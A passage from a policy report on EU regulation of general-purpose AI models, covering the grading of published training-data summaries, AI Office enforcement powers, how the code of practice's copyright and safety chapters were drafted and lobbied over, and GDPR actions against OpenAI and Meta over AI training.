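| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | No contact details for the company itself; no version information |
| SmolLM3-3B, Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | A missing field on synthetic data; a web page that is hard to save |
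| Bielik v3 11B, SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | Details of public datasets left to outside documents |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | Missing sections and evasive answers |

Microsoft's document has no section on user data. In the field for public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document scored 3.7% for transparency on public datasets and zero on crawled data. But the researchers were unsure whether Microsoft meant it as an official summary, and Phi-4 dates from December 2024, so Microsoft has until August 2027 to publish one.

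Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in a companion article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, that if small teams can meet the disclosure requirements, rich laboratories can too. The results support this only in part. Bria trained only on licensed data, for which the form requires very little. Apertus and SmolLM3 earned full marks for transparency on crawled data, but most of the checks in that section did not apply to them. A company that crawls the web itself, trains on customers' chats and buys private datasets has far more to disclose. It also has far more staff to do it, so the comparison still reflects badly on the laboratories that published nothing.

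The scores measure only how well a developer filled in a form, and nobody has checked the answers against the data. One researcher graded each summary and another reviewed the grades, so the lack of recorded disagreement is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between two independent graders would be. The researchers chose the scoring weights themselves and did not test the summaries on rightsholders. Of the four developers they contacted, only the Apertus team had replied by the time of writing. It accepted the faults the researchers had found and promised to address them in its next summary.

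Some of the problems came from the Commission's own rules. In the template, developers are asked to link to the base model's summary if one exists, but not to explain why if there isn't one. Developers must publish the summary on their official website and wherever they distribute the model, but there is no central register, so when a summary can't be found, it is hard to tell whether it was ever published. The researchers recommended more structured questions and a central EU site for all the summaries.

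### What the enforcement date changed

Maynard thought the law's timetable explained most of the gaps. Developers have two extra years to publish summaries for models released before 2 August 2025, and he wrote that those without one were "mostly sitting on the transitional deadline". In July 2026 he counted eleven models from seven providers with summaries on the template, and named Anthropic, Mistral and xAI as absent. But the extension doesn't cover the Mistral 3 models, released in December 2025, or GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the cut-off, so it can't explain Mistral's absence or OpenAI's long delay. Open Future's explanation is more likely, that developers were delaying until the AI Office could punish them.

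OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gives the count at that point in its title. By early December, the lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, including some from all six of the companies that had published none in January. It also listed 46 models, 14 of them Google's, that seemed to need a summary but for which the lab could find none.

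Developers published more summaries, but not necessarily good ones. On the tracker, no model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI has scored above C+ on either measure. The top grades still go mostly to open or European projects such as Pleias, Apertus and OpenLLM France. In August the lab accused most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations".

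OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how a developer can complete every section and still reveal little. OpenAI met the deadline by finishing the summary on 2 September, a day before the model's release. It ticks the top size band for all four media and names only Common Crawl under large public datasets. On whether it has licences from rightsholders, it ticks a box of its own marked "Other" instead of yes or no, and refers to broad partnerships. In the field for the most relevant domains, it lists only types of site, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services.

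The summary does contain some useful information. It confirms that OpenAI may train on people's use of ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out, and it names three earlier OpenAI models whose output went into the training data. OpenAI also states that its crawler follows robots.txt, a file in which website owners list the pages crawlers should avoid. OpenAI consults a US government list of piracy sites when deciding what to exclude. A novelist could learn from the summary how to block the crawler in future, but not whether OpenAI already has her books.

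The lab had much the same complaints about an earlier OpenAI summary. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives that summary 67.6% for transparency and 47.5% for usefulness, partly because it did not properly provide the most relevant domains. A C or a D from the lab does not prove a breach of the Act, since the lab deducts marks for empty optional fields. But the domain list is mandatory, and on a plain reading of the template, describing types of site does not meet the requirement.

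### Powers, fines and the first requests

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had enforcement powers under four articles of the Act, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), order a provider to change its practices or withdraw a model (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer a request for information is itself an offence.

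The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions.

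In the same week, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. These safety questions followed several cybersecurity incidents at leading laboratories that summer.

The copyright questions may have gone to more companies because more companies have copyright duties. Virkkunen also said that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The difference in numbers therefore isn't evidence that the office puts copyright ahead of safety. But one small office is pursuing both at once, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported complaints from critics in October about the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

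A company that ignores a request faces a second request and then a fine. Accounts published up to early December mention no fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that under the Commission's draft procedural rules, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

### What the Omnibus left alone

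While the AI Office was preparing to enforce these duties, the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments agreed in 2026.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright and safety duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
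| The same duties for models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent. The delay applied to the use-based rules that the Commission had proposed in 2021. The chapter on models, which Parliament and the Council added later, kept its timetable, so the training summary and the duties on systemic risk were not delayed.

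In March 2026, members of the European Parliament called for an itemised list of the copyrighted works used in training, which would go far beyond a list of domains. Their request is not binding. If the French task force is right that the Act already permits such a list, the Commission could require one by revising the template, which it has said it may do. On the Commission's reading, requiring the list would mean amending the Act, and only the Commission can propose an amendment.

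## How did the copyright fight affect the EU code of practice and its safety chapter?

The AI Act leaves much of the detail of its copyright and systemic-risk duties to the voluntary code of practice. Because one code covered both subjects, a dispute over copyright could have delayed the safety rules or discouraged the companies they covered from signing.

### Thirteen drafters in four groups

The AI Office first planned to write the code in private but opened the process after public and political pressure, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an account from the Washington think tank CSIS. About 1,000 stakeholders attended the first plenary on 30 September 2024, more than two-thirds of them academics or individual experts.

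Thirteen independent experts wrote the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The computer scientist Nuria Oliver and the law professor Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright. The other three groups dealt with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald's group worked on identifying and assessing it, and the group under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, worked on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on how companies should govern the risk internally.

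The drafters worked fast. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) asked for written comments by 28 November. The drafters received 354 submissions and published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December 2024, three weeks after the comment deadline. In it, they warned that some passages were unchanged only because they had not yet worked on them. The third draft followed in March 2025. The final text was published on 10 July, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May and 23 days before the duties it explains took effect.

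### The copyright measures, draft by draft

All four versions of the code committed companies to using crawlers that obey robots.txt. Most of the other copyright measures became more demanding in the second draft and weaker in the third. The final text restored firm wording in some places and dropped one measure.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
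| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | Best efforts to comply | Best efforts, in proportion to the company's size | Best efforts, for agreed or widely adopted protocols | Comply with protocols that a standards body has adopted, or that are widely used and agreed in EU-level talks |
| Pirate sites | Reasonable measures to avoid them, for example by using the Commission's watch list | Reasonable measures to avoid widely known ones | Reasonable efforts to avoid those that European courts or authorities have recognised | Avoid those that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers |
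| Datasets from other parties | Reasonable checks before signing a contract | Seek assurances and test them; otherwise examine samples | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt | No specific commitment |
| Infringing output | Reasonable measures to reduce the risk | Best efforts to prevent overfitting | Reasonable efforts to limit memorisation that leads to repeated infringement | Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards |
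| Complaints | Companies "encouraged" to accept them | Must accept complaints about the use of particular works | Must accept complaints about breaches of the code; may refuse excessive ones | Must accept complaints about breaches of the code and act on them within a reasonable time |

(Overfitting means training a model so closely on its examples that it tends to reproduce them.)

The measure on third-party datasets changed most. Under the second draft, a developer buying news articles from a data broker would have made reasonable efforts to get the broker's assurance that the collection complied with copyright law, and to check whether that assurance was plausible. If the assurance was inadequate, the developer would have examined a random sample of the articles. Under the third draft, the developer could have checked the broker's website to see whether the broker's crawler obeyed robots.txt.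 The final chapter contains no commitment to check, though it notes that copyright law still applies to such data.

Although the second draft was stronger on some points, its copyright section left out a record-keeping measure from the first. Under that measure, companies would have kept a record of their data sources and permissions, which the AI Office could have demanded in order to monitor their copyright policies.

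Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, show how the third draft weakened the code. Companies no longer had to publish a summary of their copyright policy and only had to consider doing so. The performance indicators that would have documented compliance were removed from every part of the code. A novelist could have complained under the second draft that a company trained on her book without permission, but under the third she could complain only that it had broken the code. *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that European law requires developers to respect a valid opt-out, not to make their "best efforts", so a company that trained in the EU could follow the draft and still infringe copyright.

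The last round of drafting, however, made some copyright commitments stricter. Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) found that firm commitments had replaced "best efforts" throughout the copyright chapter. Signatories must now keep their crawlers off the listed pirate sites, rather than just try to. Developers of open models must also warn users against infringing uses, which the third draft had not required.

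But the final chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), is narrower than its firm language suggests. Its commitments on pirate sites, paywalls and opt-outs apply only when a company or its contractor crawls the web. Communia's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) criticised this limit in the third draft, but the final version kept it. The commitments therefore don't cover a developer that downloads a ready-made pirate library of books, as Anthropic did before its $1.5 billion settlement. Such a developer could still be sued, and its general copyright policy would still have to cover all of copyright law.

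The measure on output changed for a more technical reason. Communia (2025) reported that one of the chairs told participants "memorisation" had no legal definition. The final text refers instead to preventing infringing outputs. A developer can presumably meet this with a filter that blocks recognisable song lyrics, even if the lyrics remain in the model's weights. The Munich court that ruled for GEMA treated lyrics held in the weights as copies, so a filter might satisfy the code and still leave the developer liable in Germany. The copyright chapter itself says that following it does not amount to complying with copyright law.

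### Who asked for the changes

The best evidence on lobbying comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and another group that campaigns against corporate influence. The two groups obtained papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments about the earlier drafts. The companies objected to the checks on outside datasets and to the commitment on lawful access, which they said would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law". The third draft cut back the dataset checks and replaced the lawful access commitment with a narrower rule on paywalls and pirate sites.

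BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, told the Swedish government that copyright was the "make or break" chapter because it touched on how companies collect data. An unnamed employee of an AI governance non-profit said the industry had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

The drafts support what the campaigners wrote about datasets and complaints, but the campaigners overstated one change. They wrote that a ban on infringing uses of models had become a "reasonable efforts" clause. The third draft kept the ban, except for open-source models, and the weaker clause replaced a different measure, on overfitting.

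Their report also describes how much easier it was for model developers to be heard. These companies had their own workshops with the chairs, and nearly half of those on the reported list were American. The other 350 or so organisations took part in large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance, voted on them, and could react only with emojis while others spoke. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and were told there that only minor changes were still possible. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council, which represents book authors, asked for a list of participants but never received one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

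Google had the opposite complaint. It told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but numbers did not determine who got a hearing. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that near the end the Commission met separately with a few leading American firms and showed the latest text only to them. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. They argued that because the EU judged the code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, those companies could weaken it by threatening not to sign.

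### What happened to the safety text

The safety and security part of the code also shrank, from 19 commitments in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final version. Freshfields attributes the last reduction to merging commitments and moving technical material to annexes, so the content shrank less than the number of commitments did, though some of the changes were substantive.

The main quarrel was about which risks every company must assess. The second draft made assessment compulsory for "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and optional for "additional risks for consideration", such as risks to infrastructure and fundamental rights. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for large-scale illegal discrimination to move to the optional list, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and the third draft moved it there. Members of the European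 Parliament protested to the Commission that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law they had passed (ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of big tech* (2025)). The American government's mission to the EU, meanwhile, had sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, Euronews (2025) reported in April.

The final text drops the two lists. Companies must now look into whether other risks, including major accidents and harm to mental health, are systemic, as Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, explain. The authors, at the European Policy Centre in Brussels, welcome this and the survival of outside evaluation for new models. They regret that the separate commitment to protect whistleblowers has gone. (Promises not to retaliate against staff remain, inside a commitment on company culture.)

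Two other late changes favoured developers. The third draft set a minimum security standard for model weights, strong enough to keep out well-resourced criminals and other non-state attackers. The final version lets companies choose and justify their own security goal, with the old standard only as a reference point. It also lets them skip publishing a summary of the risk report for a model no more dangerous than one they have already assessed. The record-keeping rules became stricter, and companies must now keep records of a serious incident for at least five years instead of three.

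In the last round, the safety chapter lost some of its firm requirements while the copyright chapter gained some. A spokesman for CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, likewise said that the safety measures had been streamlined but the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. No account of the drafting reports that developers accepted firmer copyright wording in exchange for an easier safety chapter, and different people wrote the two texts. Developers may also have found the firm wording on crawling easy to accept once the checks on purchased datasets had gone.

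### Three chapters that companies could sign separately

The first two drafts were single documents with one run of numbers. The final code has three chapters with separate authors:

| Chapter | Commitments | Measures | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 1 | 3 | All providers of general-purpose models, except open-source ones without systemic risk |
| Copyright | 1 | 5 | All providers of general-purpose models |
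| Safety and security | 10 | More than 30 | Only providers of models with systemic risk |

The copyright chapter is six pages long. The safety chapter, which covers risks such as biological weapons, is much longer, but only a few companies need it. A small developer might therefore have to think about copyright but not about the safety chapter.

The Commission and the member states confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. According to Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025), the AI Office promised that until August 2026 it would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments merely because they had not carried them all out immediately. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies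 sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the first to join, and Anthropic also signed.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it "supports AI safety", but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" (The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). It did not sign the transparency chapter either, so copyright was not its only objection. xAI must still show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on copyright and transparency.

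Meta refused to sign any of the three chapters. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers (Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also said that some measures went far beyond the Act, but he is not reported to have singled out copyright. Although Meta had cause to dislike the copyright chapter, having faced a lawsuit over books it downloaded from pirate libraries, it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did two weeks later. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that Meta had announced in February, before the third draft, that it wouldn't sign. A better copyright chapter would probably not have persuaded Meta to sign.

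### The creators' verdict

The groups that the copyright chapter was supposed to help also opposed it. A coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders said that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft" (STM's *Joint statement on the third draft*). They argued that "reasonable efforts" could not satisfy a law that forbids infringement, and objected that developers could treat robots.txt as the only binding opt-out. *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, by the Swedish anti-piracy group Rättighetsalliansen, added that courts take so long to recognise a pirate site that developers could meanwhile copy nearly anything from sites not yet recognised.

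On 30 July 2025, forty organisations rejected the final code as well, along with the Commission's guidelines and the template for the public training summary. In IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), they wrote that the Act's copyright provisions were meant to help rightsholders enforce their rights, but that the Commission had "largely ignored" the people concerned. They called the outcome a "missed opportunity" that benefited only the companies infringing their rights. They asked the Commission to revisit the whole package and asked Parliament and the member states to challenge the process.

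The final text removed much of the "reasonable efforts" wording that rightsholders had attacked in March, so the claim that nobody listened to them is too strong. But they lost on the larger questions. The copyright chapter says nothing specific about datasets that others have compiled, and rightsholders still have limited control over which opt-outs count. They had also wanted the code to promote the principle that developers should seek permission first, but it could hardly have done so because the Act accepts the EU's 2019 opt-out rule.

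The March statement was the copyright dispute's most direct threat to the safety text. The coalition asked the Commission not to approve the code, which at that point would have meant rejecting the safety part too. Nothing in the statement suggests that its signatories intended this or had a view on safety frameworks. The Commission went ahead with the code despite the statement.

### Did copyright cost the safety chapter anything?

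The argument that the copyright fight delayed the code rests on the drafting schedule. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and the final text ten weeks late, and insiders described copyright as the most bitterly contested subject in the process. Copyright and safety also shared the AI Office's limited staff and the limited time in plenary meetings.

But copyright took up little of the drafters' effort. Only Peukert and his vice-chair, Céline Castets-Renard, signed the copyright section in its last two versions, while nine of the thirteen experts led the groups on systemic risk. A dispute about robots.txt didn't take Bengio's group away from its work on safeguards. The quarrel over the two lists of risks and the pressure from Washington also delayed the safety text. Nobody involved has said publicly how much of the ten weeks was due to copyright, so any estimate would be a guess.

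The argument about signatures is easier to test. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all face copyright suits or have settled them, and all four signed the copyright chapter, so the final version evidently did not deter the developers with the most to lose. The second draft might have deterred them. If so, the Commission kept their signatures by dropping the checks on outside datasets. That concession hurt rightsholders, but there is no sign that it weakened the safety chapter.

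Dividing the code into separate chapters made a clear difference in one case. xAI, a developer of frontier models, committed to the detailed practices in the safety chapter without accepting the copyright provisions. Its hostility to those provisions suggests that it would have refused to sign a single code containing both. The gain is modest, since Article 55 of the Act binds xAI whether it signs or not. But without the chapter, xAI would have had to devise its own way of meeting that article, and the AI Office would have had to judge whether it was good enough.

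Letting companies choose chapters separately took leverage away from rightsholders. Under a single code, a company that wanted the legal reassurance of the safety chapter would have had to accept the copyright measures too. This may be why the separation suited people worried about catastrophic risk better than it suited rightsholders, although no public record shows that either group asked for it.

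### Since the signing

The list of signatories has shrunk. Euronews counted about 26 companies on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 that have signed the whole code, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba still have not signed. The signatories now meet in a Signatory Taskforce under the AI Office, which is supposed to make sure they apply the code consistently.

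The code has not changed since July 2025. Torchio and Goodger expect a review by 2027 at the latest and want changes to both the copyright and safety chapters. They want the copyright measures to cover ways of collecting data other than crawling, such as live data streams and connected devices. On safety, they want developers to send interim risk reports to the AI Office before releasing a model, because a regulator that first learns of a dangerous ability at launch may be too late to do much about it.

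## What did complaints about personal data in training sets change?

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, forced ChatGPT offline in Italy in March 2023, more than three years before the AI Office could order a developer to withdraw a model. The Garante did not need to own any of the training data or prove a financial loss. Copyright owners generally have to sue, but privacy authorities can open a case themselves and order a company to stop using people's data while they investigate.

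### Consent or "legitimate interests"

A developer that trains on a crawl of the web cannot realistically ask for consent, because it doesn't know whom the pages mention. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, issued draft guidelines on scraping for generative AI. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* reads them as effectively ruling out consent and treating legitimate interests as the likeliest legal basis. (In the United States, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require consent instead.)

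A developer that relies on legitimate interests must pass three tests. It must have a genuine and lawful interest, which can be commercial. It must need the data to pursue that interest, with no less intrusive option that would work as well. The rights of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh its interest.

Training on sensitive data is harder to justify. Any large crawl will contain information about people's health, religion, politics or sexuality, and Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using it unless an exception applies, such as when the person has explicitly consented or has plainly made the information public.

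Requests for erasure are hard to meet because training on a person's details slightly changes many weights, which also store unrelated information. The developer can retrain the model without the data, which is expensive, or block the person's name in the chatbot's answers, which leaves the information in the weights. The developer can also leave the data out of future training and hope that the data's influence fades.

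### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected to the breach, but also to OpenAI training without a legal basis, not informing the people whose data it used and not checking users' ages. OpenAI then blocked Italian users.

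ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after OpenAI had published an explanation of how it used personal data for training, given Europeans a form for objecting to that use, and added an age check for Italian users. OpenAI did not have to retrain the model or remove anyone's data from it first.

The investigation continued for 21 months. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a public information campaign, as Xinhua's *Italian regulator fines OpenAI 15 mln euros for personal data abuses* (2024) reported. The regulator found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data without an adequate legal basis.

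Neither penalty survived. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* explains that the court based its ruling on the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which a company with its main European base in one country answers chiefly to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no European base at the time of the breach, but it had set one up in Ireland before the Garante reached its decision. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) points out that the court never examined whether the training was lawful, so the annulment leaves open whether the Garante was right about OpenAI's legal basis.

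### Meta's delay and the Board's opinion

In June 2024, Meta, which had its European base in Ireland, announced that from 26 June it would train its AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns, as did a German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW. Meta postponed the plan, citing feedback from regulators, although nobody had formally banned it.

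That September the Irish regulator asked the EDPB for a common European position. The Board replied in December with the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024). It accepted that legitimate interests could justify training but left the assessment of each case to national authorities. It also considered whether unlawful training makes a model's later use unlawful. Slides from the Board's secretariat, EDPB (2025), set out three scenarios. Suppose a company trains a model on posts from a medical forum without a valid legal basis:

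- If the model retains personal data and the same company runs it, the authority must judge whether the original breach makes that use unlawful too.
- If another company runs the model, the breach can affect its position as well, so it needs to check how the developer trained the model.
- If someone properly anonymises the model before it goes into use, the breach does not carry over. The authority can still act against the original training.

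According to the EDPB's summary, the third scenario applies only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into the model or extract that data by querying it.

The remedies can be severe. An authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase part of the training set. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed* (2024) notes that an authority can even order the developer to erase the model itself, if that is proportionate given the harm and the possibility of retraining. The AI Act's power to withdraw a model from the market is milder, since the developer keeps the model. But neither the Garante nor the Irish regulator ordered OpenAI or Meta to delete a model.

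Meta returned to the Irish regulator with a revised plan that included a right to object and technical measures to remove identifying details. The regulator did not prohibit the plan but asked for a report on how well the safeguards worked. Meta set a new start date of 27 May 2025, about a year later than it first planned, according to Freshfields.

### The Cologne ruling

Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's AI training before it began. Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025) reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner also opened urgent proceedings to bar Meta from using German users' data for at least three months. The court ruled for Meta on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start.

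In the judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant adapted to regional customs. The association argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data instead of personal data, and that it had to show it needed each item. The judges saw no reliable alternative in the time available. They added that a test no developer could pass would contradict the Board's view that legitimate interests can justify training.

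In balancing Meta's interests against users', the court relied on the fact that the posts were already public and that users had about six weeks to object. It did not accept all of Meta's arguments, finding that users could not have expected Meta to train AI on their posts before 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement, even though other companies already scraped the web. For posts made before that date, it considered the right to object enough protection.

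People cannot use Meta's objection tool for information about them that appears on someone else's account. For example, a school might post a class photograph on its public page with a caption that mentions a pupil's illness. The pupil cannot use the tool for that post, and neither can the school, because Meta did not offer it for institutional accounts. The caption is also sensitive data that the pupil never made public. The court nevertheless held, by analogy with an earlier European ruling on search engines, that the ban in Article 9 would apply only once the person asked Meta to remove the information. It acknowledged that deletion from a trained model is only partly possible. Meta said it would leave such data out of later training runs, and the judges thought the information would then fade.

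The court also used the AI Act in Meta's favour. One of the Act's stated aims is for the EU to become a global leader in safe, trustworthy and ethical AI, and the judges reasoned that this would hardly be possible if privacy law prevented training on mass data. They refused to count disinformation, manipulation or other harm that the finished system might cause. They considered these risks too uncertain to weigh at the training stage and said that people could pursue them separately.

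All this came from an urgent proceeding, in which Meta only had to show that its version of the facts was more likely than not. The judges could not refer questions to the EU's highest court, and they said that the court in a full trial might have to refer questions about sensitive data. The judgment is final, but the parties can still seek a full trial, as heise's *Urgent decision* explains. The ruling also concerned a platform's own users, who can receive an email and click a button to object. People whose details a developer scrapes from elsewhere usually get no email and have no button to click.

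### Writing the permission into law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the question by adding Article 88c to the GDPR. The article, part of the Digital Omnibus, would state that developers may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, though they would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights. The privacy part of the package is still under negotiation, but the part that changed the AI Act's timetable became law in July 2026.

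EU governments first rejected the idea of permitting AI to use personal data, which Agence Europe reported in April 2026 under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October the Council adopted a position that included the permission, now numbered Article 88bis.

| | Law in force | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Council's position, October 2026 |
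|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests as a basis for AI training | Possible, but the GDPR does not mention AI | Written into the GDPR | Written into the GDPR |
| Right to object | Developer can refuse if it has compelling grounds | Developer cannot override it | The existing right, for all AI uses of personal data |
| Definition of personal data | Broad | Narrower | Unchanged, with new rules for data under pseudonyms |

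The Council's version may therefore protect objectors less than the Commission's, which included a right to object that developers could not override, according to the interest group EAIF (2026). On sensitive data, the Council's text is stricter than the Cologne ruling in one respect. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that such data could remain in training sets only by accident, and a company that found any would have to delete it without waiting for a request. If deletion was technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

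The privacy group noyb, led by the campaigner Max Schrems, called the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argued that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail and that the safeguards merely repeat existing law (noyb's *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026)). The criticism of the safeguards is fair, but the claim that companies would automatically prevail goes too far if Cornelißen is right that the balancing test remains. Even so, a developer could cite the new article whenever a regulator questioned its legal basis. noyb also complained that governments had agreed to this while AI executives were warning about the dangers of their own products, though the article would do nothing about those dangers.

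noyb counted Germany among the supporters, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against the position along with Austria and Estonia. Germany's vote was hardly a defence of privacy. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, writes that it had wanted to exempt some companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR altogether. Estonia, with Bulgaria and Latvia, had objected to the AI clause because the GDPR does not otherwise single out particular technologies.

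The European Parliament plans to adopt its position in February 2027, and negotiations can start only after that. Its two lead negotiators disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, says she will accept no compromises on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda". They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through.

### A brake built for another purpose

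Privacy regulators in Europe could halt an AI service before any safety regulator there could. The Garante used this power within ten days of the breach, and OpenAI complied. Meta's case was slower, but regulators intervened at an earlier stage, delaying the use of data before training had started. The AI Office can withdraw a model once it is on the market. The Irish Data Protection Commission has said that the Board's opinion will support its work with companies before they launch new models in the EU, which is the kind of early contact safety researchers have long wanted.

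This power was limited, though. Italy's order kept ChatGPT from Italian users, but the service kept running elsewhere. The objections to Meta's plan kept Meta from using one source of data, but it could still train models on other material. The Rome ruling also makes it harder for a national authority to act alone in penalising a developer based in Ireland. Such an authority may still be able to take short emergency measures on its own territory, like those Hamburg considered.

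A more basic objection is that privacy law addresses a different harm. OpenAI got ChatGPT back online with a notice, a form and an age check, none of which changed what the model could do. Meta's safeguards were similar. If a regulator had discovered in 2023 that a chatbot could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, it would have had no grounds to intervene under the GDPR as long as personal data was handled lawfully. A developer that completely anonymised its model could avoid the GDPR's rules on running it, however dangerous the model was.

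A delay could still have helped safety if somebody had used the time to test for dangerous abilities. Neither regulator asked for such tests, and neither had much legal basis to. The episodes did show that a large developer will switch off a service in a European country when an authority orders it to, which is useful for the AI Office to know. They are much weaker evidence that a developer would comply with an order that required months of retraining.

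The AI Office's power over developers has grown, while that of privacy authorities may shrink. The AI Office gained its authority over general-purpose models in August 2026. Two months later, the Council voted for a change that would weaken the main privacy objection to training, which the Garante raised in 2023, that a developer has no legal basis for it at all. If Parliament agrees, a privacy authority could still stop a developer that ignored objections or lacked safeguards.

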